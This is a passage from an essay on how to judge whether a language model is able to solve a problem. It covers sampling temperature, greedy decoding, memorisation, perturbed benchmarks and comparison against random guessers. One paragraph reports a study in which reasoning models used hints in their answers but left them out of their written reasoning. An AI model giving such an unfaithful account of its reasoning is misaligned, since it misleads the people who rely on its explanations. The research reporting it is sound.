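Sampling creates a more serious difficulty. The second part of the test requires the same output after an irrelevant change, but above temperature zero the output can change even when the evaluator changes nothing. Suppose that a model really adds but sometimes slips. Asked for 23 + 34, it gives 57 on 80 per cent of draws, 56 on 10 per cent and 58 on 10 per cent, and it makes the same pattern of slips on other sums. An evaluator draws one answer to the original question, one to a reworded version and one to 24 + 34. A first answer of 57 usually reappears after the rewording, but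 a slip seldom does, so the test discards most slips as non-attempts. It keeps about 59 per cent of the first answers, and 98 per cent of those are right, so the test overstates the model's 80 per cent accuracy.

Harding and Sharadin say that a model can try and fail, and their test allows for this when the failures are systematic. For example, a model that always fails to carry would give the same wrong answer to both wordings of a question. The test goes wrong when errors are scattered, as they often are in sampled answers. For the one-in-fifty model, a thousand draws contain about 20 right answers, and each has only a 2 per cent chance of matching the answer to a reworded question, so on average fewer than one would match.

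Greedy decoding removes most of this variation, but it tests the model under different conditions. The evaluator wanted to know about the sampled answers.

### Comparing distributions instead of answers

The following repair is a suggestion made here, not one of Harding and Sharadin's. It applies both parts of their test to the distribution of a model's final answers rather than to one output. The evaluator draws many answers to the original question, the reworded one and the changed one, and measures how far apart the distributions are. A standard measure is the total variation distance:

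d(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

P(y) and Q(y) are the probabilities of answer y to the two questions, and the sum runs over all answers. The distance is 0 when the distributions are the same and 1 when they have no answer in common.

| How the model answers 23 + 34 | Distance when 23 becomes 24 | Distance after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| It adds, with the slips described above | 0.8 | 0 |
| It obeys "output 57" | 0 | 0 |
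| It picks evenly from 50 to 60 | 0 | 0 |

The imperfect adder now passes, and its slips count as failed attempts. The random picker still fails, now for the better reason that its answers don't depend on the numbers in the sum. Real samples never match exactly, so the evaluator should compare the distance between answers to the original and reworded questions with the distance between two batches of answers to the original.

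A large distance after a relevant change isn't enough to show competence, because a model that misunderstood every question might give a different wrong answer to each. The probability also has to move towards the new right answer. For the adder, the probability of 58 rises from 10 per cent to 80 per cent when 23 becomes 24.

Changing the problem helps distinguish competence from luck when p, the probability that a single draw is correct, is very low. Suppose one model works through a very hard problem and is right on 7 draws in 10,000, while another guesses an integer and is right on 10. No minimum value of p can include the first model and exclude the second. An evaluator could instead change the problem so that it has a different answer, then draw 10,000 more times from each model. The guesser would again give the old answer about ten times. The working model would hardly ever give the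 old answer, and would give the new one about seven times if the new problem were as hard as the old one. If the change made no difference to the working model's answers, the probability that seven occurrences of the old answer would all fall in the first 10,000 draws would be 1 in 128.

Harding and Sharadin acknowledge limits to the repair in their own test. In a translation task, almost any change to the input matters. It can also be hard to tell when a rewording differs enough from a text the model memorised. And the comparison describes a model's answers in general, so it can't show whether a particular right answer was lucky.

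### Old problems with new numbers

Researchers have been changing test problems in this way for years, often to look for coincidental success. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested BERT, an early language model, on judging whether one sentence follows from another. It scored well on the standard test, largely because it tended to accept any second sentence made up of words from the first. When the researchers wrote pairs where this rule fails, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor", its accuracy fell sharply. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that such shortcuts don't explain success that holds up when circumstances vary. If a shortcut worked in every case, Harding and Sharadin would accept that the model had the ability and exercised it by using the shortcut.

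In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60 per cent of each problem in the MATH500 set. It reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6 per cent of the problems and gave the right final answer to 53.6 per cent. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On problems published after the Qwen model's release, its share of exact completions fell to zero. A model that answers a question it has only partly seen has probably memorised it. Qwen2.5-32B, the base model in the comparison where reasoning was marked as well as answers, belongs to the same family, so memorisation may account for some of its right answers on older problem sets too.

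Other studies gave models complete but altered problems. *Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) changed the variables and constants in university competition problems. OpenAI's o1-preview, the strongest model tested, scored 41.9 per cent on the originals and 19.6 percentage points lower on the altered versions. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) changed problems so that the original method no longer worked. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 16.5 percentage points lower on the changed problems, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 12.9 points lower.

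A problem that requires a new method may simply be harder, so some of the fall in *MATH-Perturb* would have happened to a model with no memory of the originals. But *MATH-Perturb* did find models applying a familiar method without checking that it still fitted. New constants should usually affect difficulty less, so the fall in *Putnam-AXIOM* is better evidence of memorisation. Still, o1-preview solved more than a fifth of the variations, which memorised answers can't explain. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) recommends looking for the best explanation of a mixed record like this one, and points out that an isolated failure rarely rules out an ability.

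*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) added irrelevant remarks to school word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such remarks lowered scores by as much as 65 per cent. The models that answered 185 may have been turning every number in the text into a calculation, which gives the right answer whenever every number matters. That may explain the error better than saying they weren't trying to solve the problem, since they were still doing arithmetic on the right numbers.

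### Right answers with bad reasons

Reading a model's work is the other way to detect a lucky success. For *Proof or Bluff?* (March 2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had expert judges mark full written proofs for the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25 per cent and every other model less than 5 per cent, although several did well on competitions that mark only a final number. The gap soon narrowed for the best systems. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported experimental models whose written proofs solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

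A model's written derivation may be sound and yet not have produced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. These models could take an answer from a hint and write out other reasons for it. This is less likely with a long proof or calculation, where the answer is hard to reach without the steps.

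A model's transcript contains information that its score omits. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examined transcripts from tests that had become too easy to separate models by score. Comparing the transcripts in pairs still gave evidence of how capable the models were. In some domains, part of that evidence came from the models' reasoning and tool use, but none came from their messages.

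### A rare proof and a frequent guess

Suppose one model answers a four-option question by picking at random and is right on 25 per cent of draws. Another is right on 2 per cent of draws, each time by a sound derivation. Someone who needs one quick answer should use the first model. But we learn nothing about what that model can do from its successes, because it would have done as well without seeing the question.

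Educational testing has a standard way to describe the difference between lucky success and competence. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that every test score presupposes some theory of capability, and they describe several that come from tests of people. In one, a person either has all the skills a question needs or doesn't. Someone who has them answers correctly with probability 1 − s, where s is the chance of a slip, and someone who lacks them answers correctly with probability g, the chance of a lucky guess or a shortcut.

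Suppose that s, the chance of a wrong answer despite skill, is 0.1, and that we initially think skill and lack of skill equally likely. On a question where g, the chance of a right answer without skill, is 0.02, one right answer raises the probability of skill to 98 per cent. On a four-option question, where g is 0.25, one right answer raises it only to 78 per cent. A single success is therefore stronger evidence of skill when it would be hard to achieve by luck.

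The one-in-fifty model fits this scheme badly. Its record fits both a skilled model that slips 98 per cent of the time and an unskilled one that guesses right 2 per cent of the time, but neither is a good description of a model that occasionally writes a correct 40-step derivation. If it gets each step right 90.7 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it completes all 40 on about 2 per cent of draws (0.907^40). Its rare successes then come from a fairly reliable ability to take single steps, as the translator's rare perfect texts come from her skill with sentences. A high success rate, p, can't show that a model's successes come from such an ability, because a model that has memorised the answer can have a p of 1. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* nevertheless treats a high enough p as ensuring that a model has the features it needs to solve a problem.

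Several rival accounts of capability are based on more than single questions. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) identifies a capability with a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar questions. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) treats it as a hidden property that explains and predicts success. In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) argue that a statistical pattern isn't enough, because a capability must have a causal basis in the system. To measure a capability, an evaluator holds the model fixed, varies the task's demands, such as the number of steps, and records how the chance of success changes. Voudouris and colleagues distinguish these demands from incentives, which affect what a model is disposed to attempt. Harding and Sharadin similarly distinguish succeeding from trying.

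Varying the problem's demands would help show whether the one-in-fifty model succeeds through luck or competence. If its successes come from steps that each go right 90.7 per cent of the time, it should solve a similar problem with 20 steps about 14 per cent of the time, and one with 10 steps about 38 per cent of the time. Someone guessing from the same range of answers would do no better on the shorter problems. The prediction depends on choosing the right measure of difficulty, and Voudouris and colleagues admit that nobody yet has a mature theory of what makes a mathematical problem hard for a language model.

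## Temperature as part of the model or of its circumstances

Every success chance given so far is for a model at a particular temperature. If a model gets each of 40 steps right 90.7 per cent of the time at T = 1, its success rate per step will probably be different at T = 0.5. An operator can change this rate without changing the weights, so it is unclear how much of the ability belongs to the model and how much to the temperature setting.

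### One token at five temperatures

Suppose that a model's answer depends on one decisive token. The wrong answer has a score of 2, the right answer has a score of 1, and 1,000 irrelevant tokens have a score of −6 each. The softmax rule gives these probabilities:

| Temperature | Wrong answer | Right answer | All irrelevant tokens together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.0001 |
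| 1 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| Growing without limit | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.998 |

Raising the temperature makes the right answer more probable relative to the wrong one. The right answer is e^(−1/T) times as probable as the wrong one, which is 0.14 at T = 0.5, 0.37 at T = 1 and 0.61 at T = 2. But the thousand irrelevant tokens gain even more. The right answer is about 1.2 million times as probable as any one of them at T = 0.5, about 1,100 times at T = 1 and only 33 times at T = 2. At T = 2, the irrelevant tokens together are therefore 30 times as probable as the right answer. The right answer's probability peaks at 0.224, at a temperature of about 0.9.

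The model can have the same chance of success at temperatures on either side of the peak. It is right on one draw in fifty at both T = 0.26 and T = 2.3. At the lower temperature, nearly all its failures are the same wrong answer, while at the higher one about 95 per cent of its draws are irrelevant tokens.

Real answers contain many such tokens, but their success chances follow a similar curve. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) tested four models with up to 20 billion parameters on programming, mathematics and questions about what people believe. They typically drew 1,500 answers per problem at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. On nearly every problem, the success chance either started at 1 and fell as the temperature rose, or started at 0, rose to a single peak and then fell.

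### Room lighting and a steady hand

Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the function that turns a list of tokens into scores, so the temperature is a background condition, like the lighting in the room where Kevin inspects his vases. This fits how researchers work, since they vary settings like temperature while testing what they regard as one model. Some tests use the token probabilities without sampling any text.

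If temperature is part of the circumstances, the table describes one model under five sets of conditions. A wrong answer at temperature zero then doesn't prove an inability, just as Kevin's mistakes in the dark don't, and two companies that run the same weights at different temperatures offer the same model. The drawback is that Kevin can give an opinion on a vase in any light, but token scores don't become an answer without a decoding rule, so someone still has to specify which rule the model can solve the problem under.

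The alternative is to count the temperature as part of the model. The steadiness of a surgeon's hand belongs to the surgeon, not to the circumstances of the operation, so a surgeon who develops a tremor becomes less able. Temperature is more like the hand than the lighting, because it affects the system's output rather than the information it receives. The table then describes five systems with different abilities. Awkwardly, a user who changes the temperature between two questions would be asking two different models.

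A tremor does harm only if the surgeon was aiming at the right place. The model in the example is more like a marksman whose rifle sights are slightly off. With a perfectly steady hand he misses every time, with a slight shake he sometimes hits, and with a violent shake he hardly ever does. The slight shake improves his score, but it would be strange to call it a skill. He hits as often as he does because the sights are nearly right.

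Harding and Sharadin regard the boundary as largely a matter of convention, and suggest that it makes sense to treat a feature as part of a model to the extent that it stays the same in all evaluations of the model. This makes the boundary depend on who does the evaluating. If a company's customers cannot change the temperature, it is part of the model for them but still a condition for the company's engineers. The company could also make the temperature part of its customers' model just by withdrawing the setting. If the boundary is only a convention, this doesn't matter as long as people who compare results have drawn it in the same place.

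Customers usually care about what Harding and Sharadin call a deployment-specific ability. To assess it, an evaluator keeps the product's fixed settings and varies only what users can change. If a company sold the example model only with greedy decoding, the product would lack the ability to give the right answer, whether or not we attributed that ability to the weights.

### The accounts at each temperature

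On the possibility account, the model can give the right answer at every temperature above zero, but not at zero. At T = 0.05, the chance of the right answer is about two in a billion, which is enough for the model to count as able to give it. The account therefore treats T = 0 and T = 0.05 differently, although no user could tell them apart. It also treats T = 1 and T = 100 alike.

On Mandelkern's version of the conditional account, the chance that the model is able to answer correctly on a given draw is 12 per cent at T = 0.5, 22 per cent at T = 1 and 3 per cent at T = 2. What the model *would* do if someone sent the prompt is a plain fact only at temperature zero, where it would answer wrongly. An operator who can choose the temperature has more actions available, but no temperature raises the chance of a correct answer on one draw above 22.4 per cent.

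On the reliability account with a cut-off of one half, the model lacks the ability at every temperature. This doesn't depend on the particular scores, because temperature never changes the order of the tokens. A token can have a probability above one half only if it has the top score, and then greedy decoding would choose it too. With a cut-off of one in five, the model has the ability only between about T = 0.73 and T = 1.07. One could instead average the success rate over many temperatures, but someone would have to choose how to weight them, as with prompts.

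*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* defines its lower cut-off by the success chance "under the current model parameters". In the example, changing the temperature takes the right answer's probability from zero to 0.224 while the parameters stay the same, so any such definition has to include the temperature.

On the dispositional account, greedy decoding masks the model's disposition to give the right answer, by Turyn's definition, because it helps make that answer less frequent than it would otherwise be. But by the same definition, sampling at T = 1 masks the model's disposition to give the *wrong* answer, which then appears on only 59 per cent of draws. Whether a setting counts as a mask therefore depends on the setting we compare it with. T = 1 is arguably the normal setting, because basic training fits the model's probabilities to text at that temperature.

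If temperature is instead part of the model's circumstances, greedy decoding shows most plainly what the model tends to say. The model ranks the wrong answer first, and sampling sometimes stops it from giving that answer. This is hard to deny when the answer is a single token.

### Greedy decoding as a test of ability

Greedy decoding reflects a model's ability much less faithfully when answers are longer. Suppose that a model begins its solution with "Since" 40 per cent of the time and then always goes wrong. It begins with "Let", "First" or "We" 20 per cent of the time each and then always gets the answer right. At T = 1 it solves the problem on 60 per cent of draws, but greedy decoding always chooses "Since" and fails. Orly and colleagues found many problems that models fail at temperature zero but have a high chance of solving just above it, so a little randomness is usually enough to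 avoid the error in these cases.

With greedy decoding, models that write long chains of reasoning also often get stuck repeating themselves. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, measured this on AIME problems at temperatures from 0 to 1. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 30 per cent of its answers, while the larger model it was distilled from looped in 4 per cent. Looping largely disappeared as the temperature rose. According to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), companies usually recommend running such models at temperatures between 0.6 and 1, partly for this reason.

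Pipis and colleagues attribute some of the looping to what a student model fails to learn. Suppose that at some point the teacher takes the right next step 70 per cent of the time and restates a known fact 30 per cent of the time. If the student can't distinguish the right step from four others, training leads it to give each of the five a probability of 14 per cent, while the restatement keeps its 30 per cent. Greedy decoding then picks the restatement, often repeatedly, because it is the most probable option.

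Greedy decoding does hide the fact that the student gives 70 per cent of its probability to moving on, but the student still hasn't learned which step to take. A higher temperature gets it out of the loop without correcting this, and in the experiments the students' answers remained much longer than the teacher's even when they no longer looped. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap, and its role here is like that of the slight shake in the marksman's case.

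Changing the temperature can show how much greedy decoding understates a model's ability. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Qwen3 models whose weights had been compressed to 2 bits each. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.6 increased the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 60.6 to 65.0 per cent and reduced the share of its answers with loops from 28.8 to 18.0 per cent. Sampling did not overcome the damage compression had done to the 8-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy stayed at 16 to 17 per cent and whose answers nearly all looped or ran out of space at both settings.

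A success under greedy decoding can also mislead. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the GSM8K word problems. Manny pays $60 for ten karate classes, and his parents won't sign him up again if the cost is more than $10 per class attended. The task is to find how many classes he can miss, and the answer is 4 because he has to attend six. Qwen2-7B answered correctly under greedy decoding but was wrong on 89 per cent of 128 samples at T = 1.

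Song and colleagues present this as a problem that greedy decoding handles well. But in the greedy answer, the model calculates a price of 60 / 10 = 6 *dollars* per class, then subtracts that 6 from 10 to get the number of classes he can miss. This gives the right number only because the price limit and the number of classes are both 10. If the limit were $12, the right answer would be 5, but the same working would still give 4. The model would repeat this lucky success on every greedy run, so a hundred repetitions would be no better evidence of ability than one.

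### Averages that hardly move

Early experiments suggested that temperature hardly affects problem-solving. In *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Renze and Guven (2024) gave nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, 100 multiple-choice questions ten times each. Between temperatures of 0 and 1, no model's average accuracy changed by a statistically significant amount. When they raised GPT-3.5's temperature further, its text became incoherent and its accuracy fell to zero at about 1.6.

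In a larger test of GPT-3.5, Renze and Guven found that accuracy on individual problems varied significantly with temperature on two of the ten exams, one in law and one in mathematics. Some problems got easier as others got harder, so the average stayed about the same. The average is therefore the wrong figure for judging whether a model can solve a particular problem.

Multiple-choice questions also leave little room for sampling to do harm. Song and colleagues compared greedy decoding with sampling at T = 1 and found larger differences on tasks with longer answers. Llama-3-8B solved 58.5 per cent of the 164 programming problems first used for Codex with greedy decoding, and an average of 31.8 per cent with sampling. On multiple-choice questions, it scored 47.8 per cent with greedy decoding and 50.7 per cent with sampling. *EVALOOOP* (2025) found almost no difference on another programming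 test, which counted how many rounds of a repeated task, up to ten, a model could complete. Thirteen models averaged 6.38 rounds with greedy decoding and 6.37 with sampling.

The effect of temperature on accuracy depends on the task and the model. In *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026), Microsoft's Phi-4 converted nested expressions into text and back. Its accuracy fell from 35.7 per cent at temperature zero to 30.7 per cent at 0.4 and 13.9 per cent at 1. Accuracy fell most on the deepest expressions, from 34.6 to 12.7 per cent, while on the shallow ones it stayed between 53 and 63 per cent throughout. A longer task gives the model more chances to make a mistake, and a higher temperature makes each mistake more likely.

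*3DCodeBench* (2026) tested three of Google's Gemini 3 models on writing programs that build three-dimensional objects. The two stronger models did about equally well at temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1, while the weakest did best at 0.7. All three did worst at 2. The weakest model also used more reasoning tokens at temperature 0, about 63,000 per object when building from a text description.

### Able at some temperature

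Harding and Sharadin's definition requires reliable success under *some* background conditions. If temperature is a background condition, a model is able to solve a problem if it does so reliably at one or more temperatures. This is a reasonable allowance when the cut-off for reliability is high, like letting Kevin turn on the light. It becomes generous when one correct answer in many draws is enough, because every additional temperature gives the model another chance to succeed by luck.

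Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, counted a problem as solved if a model solved it at at least one temperature. They ran four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on five sets of problems in mathematics, programming and social reasoning. For each problem they generated one greedy answer and 1,024 answers at each of twelve temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2. Counting this way raised the average score by 7.3 percentage points over 1,024 draws at T = 0.6 alone. Average accuracy on a single draw was almost the same at every temperature.

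The higher score came from twelve times as many draws, so Wu and colleagues checked whether the extra draws alone could explain it. They drew 13,312 answers from one model at T = 0.7 for each of AIME 2025's 30 problems. This produced some new correct answers, but GPT-5 graded the reasoning behind them as invalid. Spreading the draws over several temperatures gained 6.67 percentage points, or two problems. The check is useful, but it covers only one model and a small test.

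Some of the evidence for individual problems is weaker than it looks. Wu and colleagues cite one problem as solvable at one temperature but not another, where the model was right on 2 of 1,024 draws at T = 0.7 and on none at T = 0.9. If the success chance were the same at both temperatures, there would be a one in four chance that both correct draws came at 0.7. Wu and colleagues read the answers and found guesses at 0.9 in place of the derivation that had worked at 0.7. That supports their view more than the counts do, but comparing twelve temperatures on dozens of problems will produce many pairs of temperatures with counts like these by chance.

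Orly and colleagues tried to explain why most people still use a single temperature if several are better. They calculated the best way to divide k draws among temperatures and found that this division did about 10 per cent better than any one fixed temperature for at least some values of k. Most of this advantage disappeared if the user chose a single temperature to suit k.

Dividing draws between two temperatures helps only if a single compromise temperature would cut the success chance by more than about half. Suppose that one problem has a 4 per cent chance of being solved at a low temperature, another has the same chance at a high temperature, and neither is ever solved at the other's temperature. With 50 draws per problem, 25 at each temperature, each problem is solved 64 per cent of the time. If a middle temperature gives both problems a 3 per cent chance, using it for all 50 draws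 solves each 78 per cent of the time. If it gives them only a 1 per cent chance, it solves each 39 per cent of the time, and dividing the draws is better. Orly and colleagues found that problems of similar difficulty seldom differ this much in which temperatures suit them, though the suitable temperatures overlap somewhat less for harder problems.

Counting a model as able if it succeeds at some temperature therefore adds few abilities to those it has at one well-chosen temperature, but it can still affect a close comparison. Wu and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B at many temperatures and found that it solved 27 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems at least once, as many as a version with further reinforcement learning. But they ran the trained version only at T = 1.4, so the original had more temperatures at which to succeed.

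### A guesser with the same spread

Raising the temperature can increase a model's score in two ways. It can allow the model to produce an answer that already has a higher probability than nearly all others, as in the example, or it can make the model's answers more varied, so that a batch of draws includes more of the possible answers.

An evaluator can separate these effects by comparing the model with a guesser whose answers are equally varied. The usual measure of variety is entropy, −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y), where P(y) is the probability of answer y. It is zero when one answer is certain and highest when all are equally likely. To build the guesser, she keeps the model's list of probabilities but assigns them to the possible answers at random. The guesser then has the same entropy as the model, but which answers it favors no longer depends on the problem.

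The table gives pass@100 for the example and for a second case, where the right answer is one of the tokens with a score of −6. The guesser's figure is an average over all the ways of assigning the probabilities.

| Temperature | Entropy in bits | Right answer scores 1 | Right answer scores −6 | Guesser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | above 0.999 | 0.00001 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 3.4 | above 0.999 | 0.020 | 0.021 |
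| 2 | 9.6 | 0.95 | 0.088 | 0.090 |
| Growing without limit | 10.0 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.095 |

When the right answer scores −6, raising the temperature increases pass@100 from one in 100,000 to almost one in ten. The model still never does better than the guesser, so the increase does not reveal a hidden ability. When the right answer scores 1, the model does far better than the guesser even at T = 2, where most of its draws are irrelevant tokens. This advantage disappears only as the temperature approaches infinity.

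For a test like the AIME, the evaluator would compare the model's final answers with random guesses. Models may favour some numbers whatever the question, so a stricter comparison would draw the guesses from the model's answers to *other* problems at the same temperature. The comparison is less useful for programs or proofs, because nobody can list the possible answers, but a random guess would almost never be correct there anyway.

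Entropy can also help in choosing a temperature. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) finds that the entropy of a model's tokens rises slowly at low temperatures, then sharply as quality drops, and it recommends sampling near the turning point. The example fits this pattern, since the entropy rises from 0.5 bits at T = 0.5 to 3.4 bits at T = 1, and the right answer is most probable at about T = 0.9. But entropy doesn't identify which draws to trust on a hard problem. Wu and colleagues found that correct answers tended to have lower entropy than wrong ones on easy problems, but not consistently on hard ones.

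### Who can set the temperature

Many commercial models no longer allow these experiments. GPT-5 mini accepts only the default temperature of 1. *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, quotes the error message the model returns when a user asks for 0.2. Braintrust, which makes tools for testing AI products, advises customers using GPT-5.1 and later models to set a temperature only when they have switched reasoning off.

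Anthropic let users of Claude Sonnet 4.5 set either the temperature or the nucleus threshold, but not both. Its later Claude Sonnet 5 accepts neither, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. Google's Gemini 3 models accepted every temperature from 0 to 2 in the *3DCodeBench* experiments, and anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can choose any temperature. The rules change between releases, so an evaluator has to check them for the model she is testing.

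When a request includes an unsupported setting, OpenAI returns an error, so the user at least knows that the request failed. OpenRouter ignores the setting, so an evaluator who asks for temperature zero may report the results as greedy when the model was in fact sampling.

When the company fixes the temperature, an outside evaluator tests the weights and the setting together. If the model fails, she can conclude that the product doesn't solve the problem, but she can't find out whether the weights would do better at another temperature. With the later GPT-5 models she could vary the temperature if she switched off the reasoning, but she would then be testing a different system from the one people use for hard problems.
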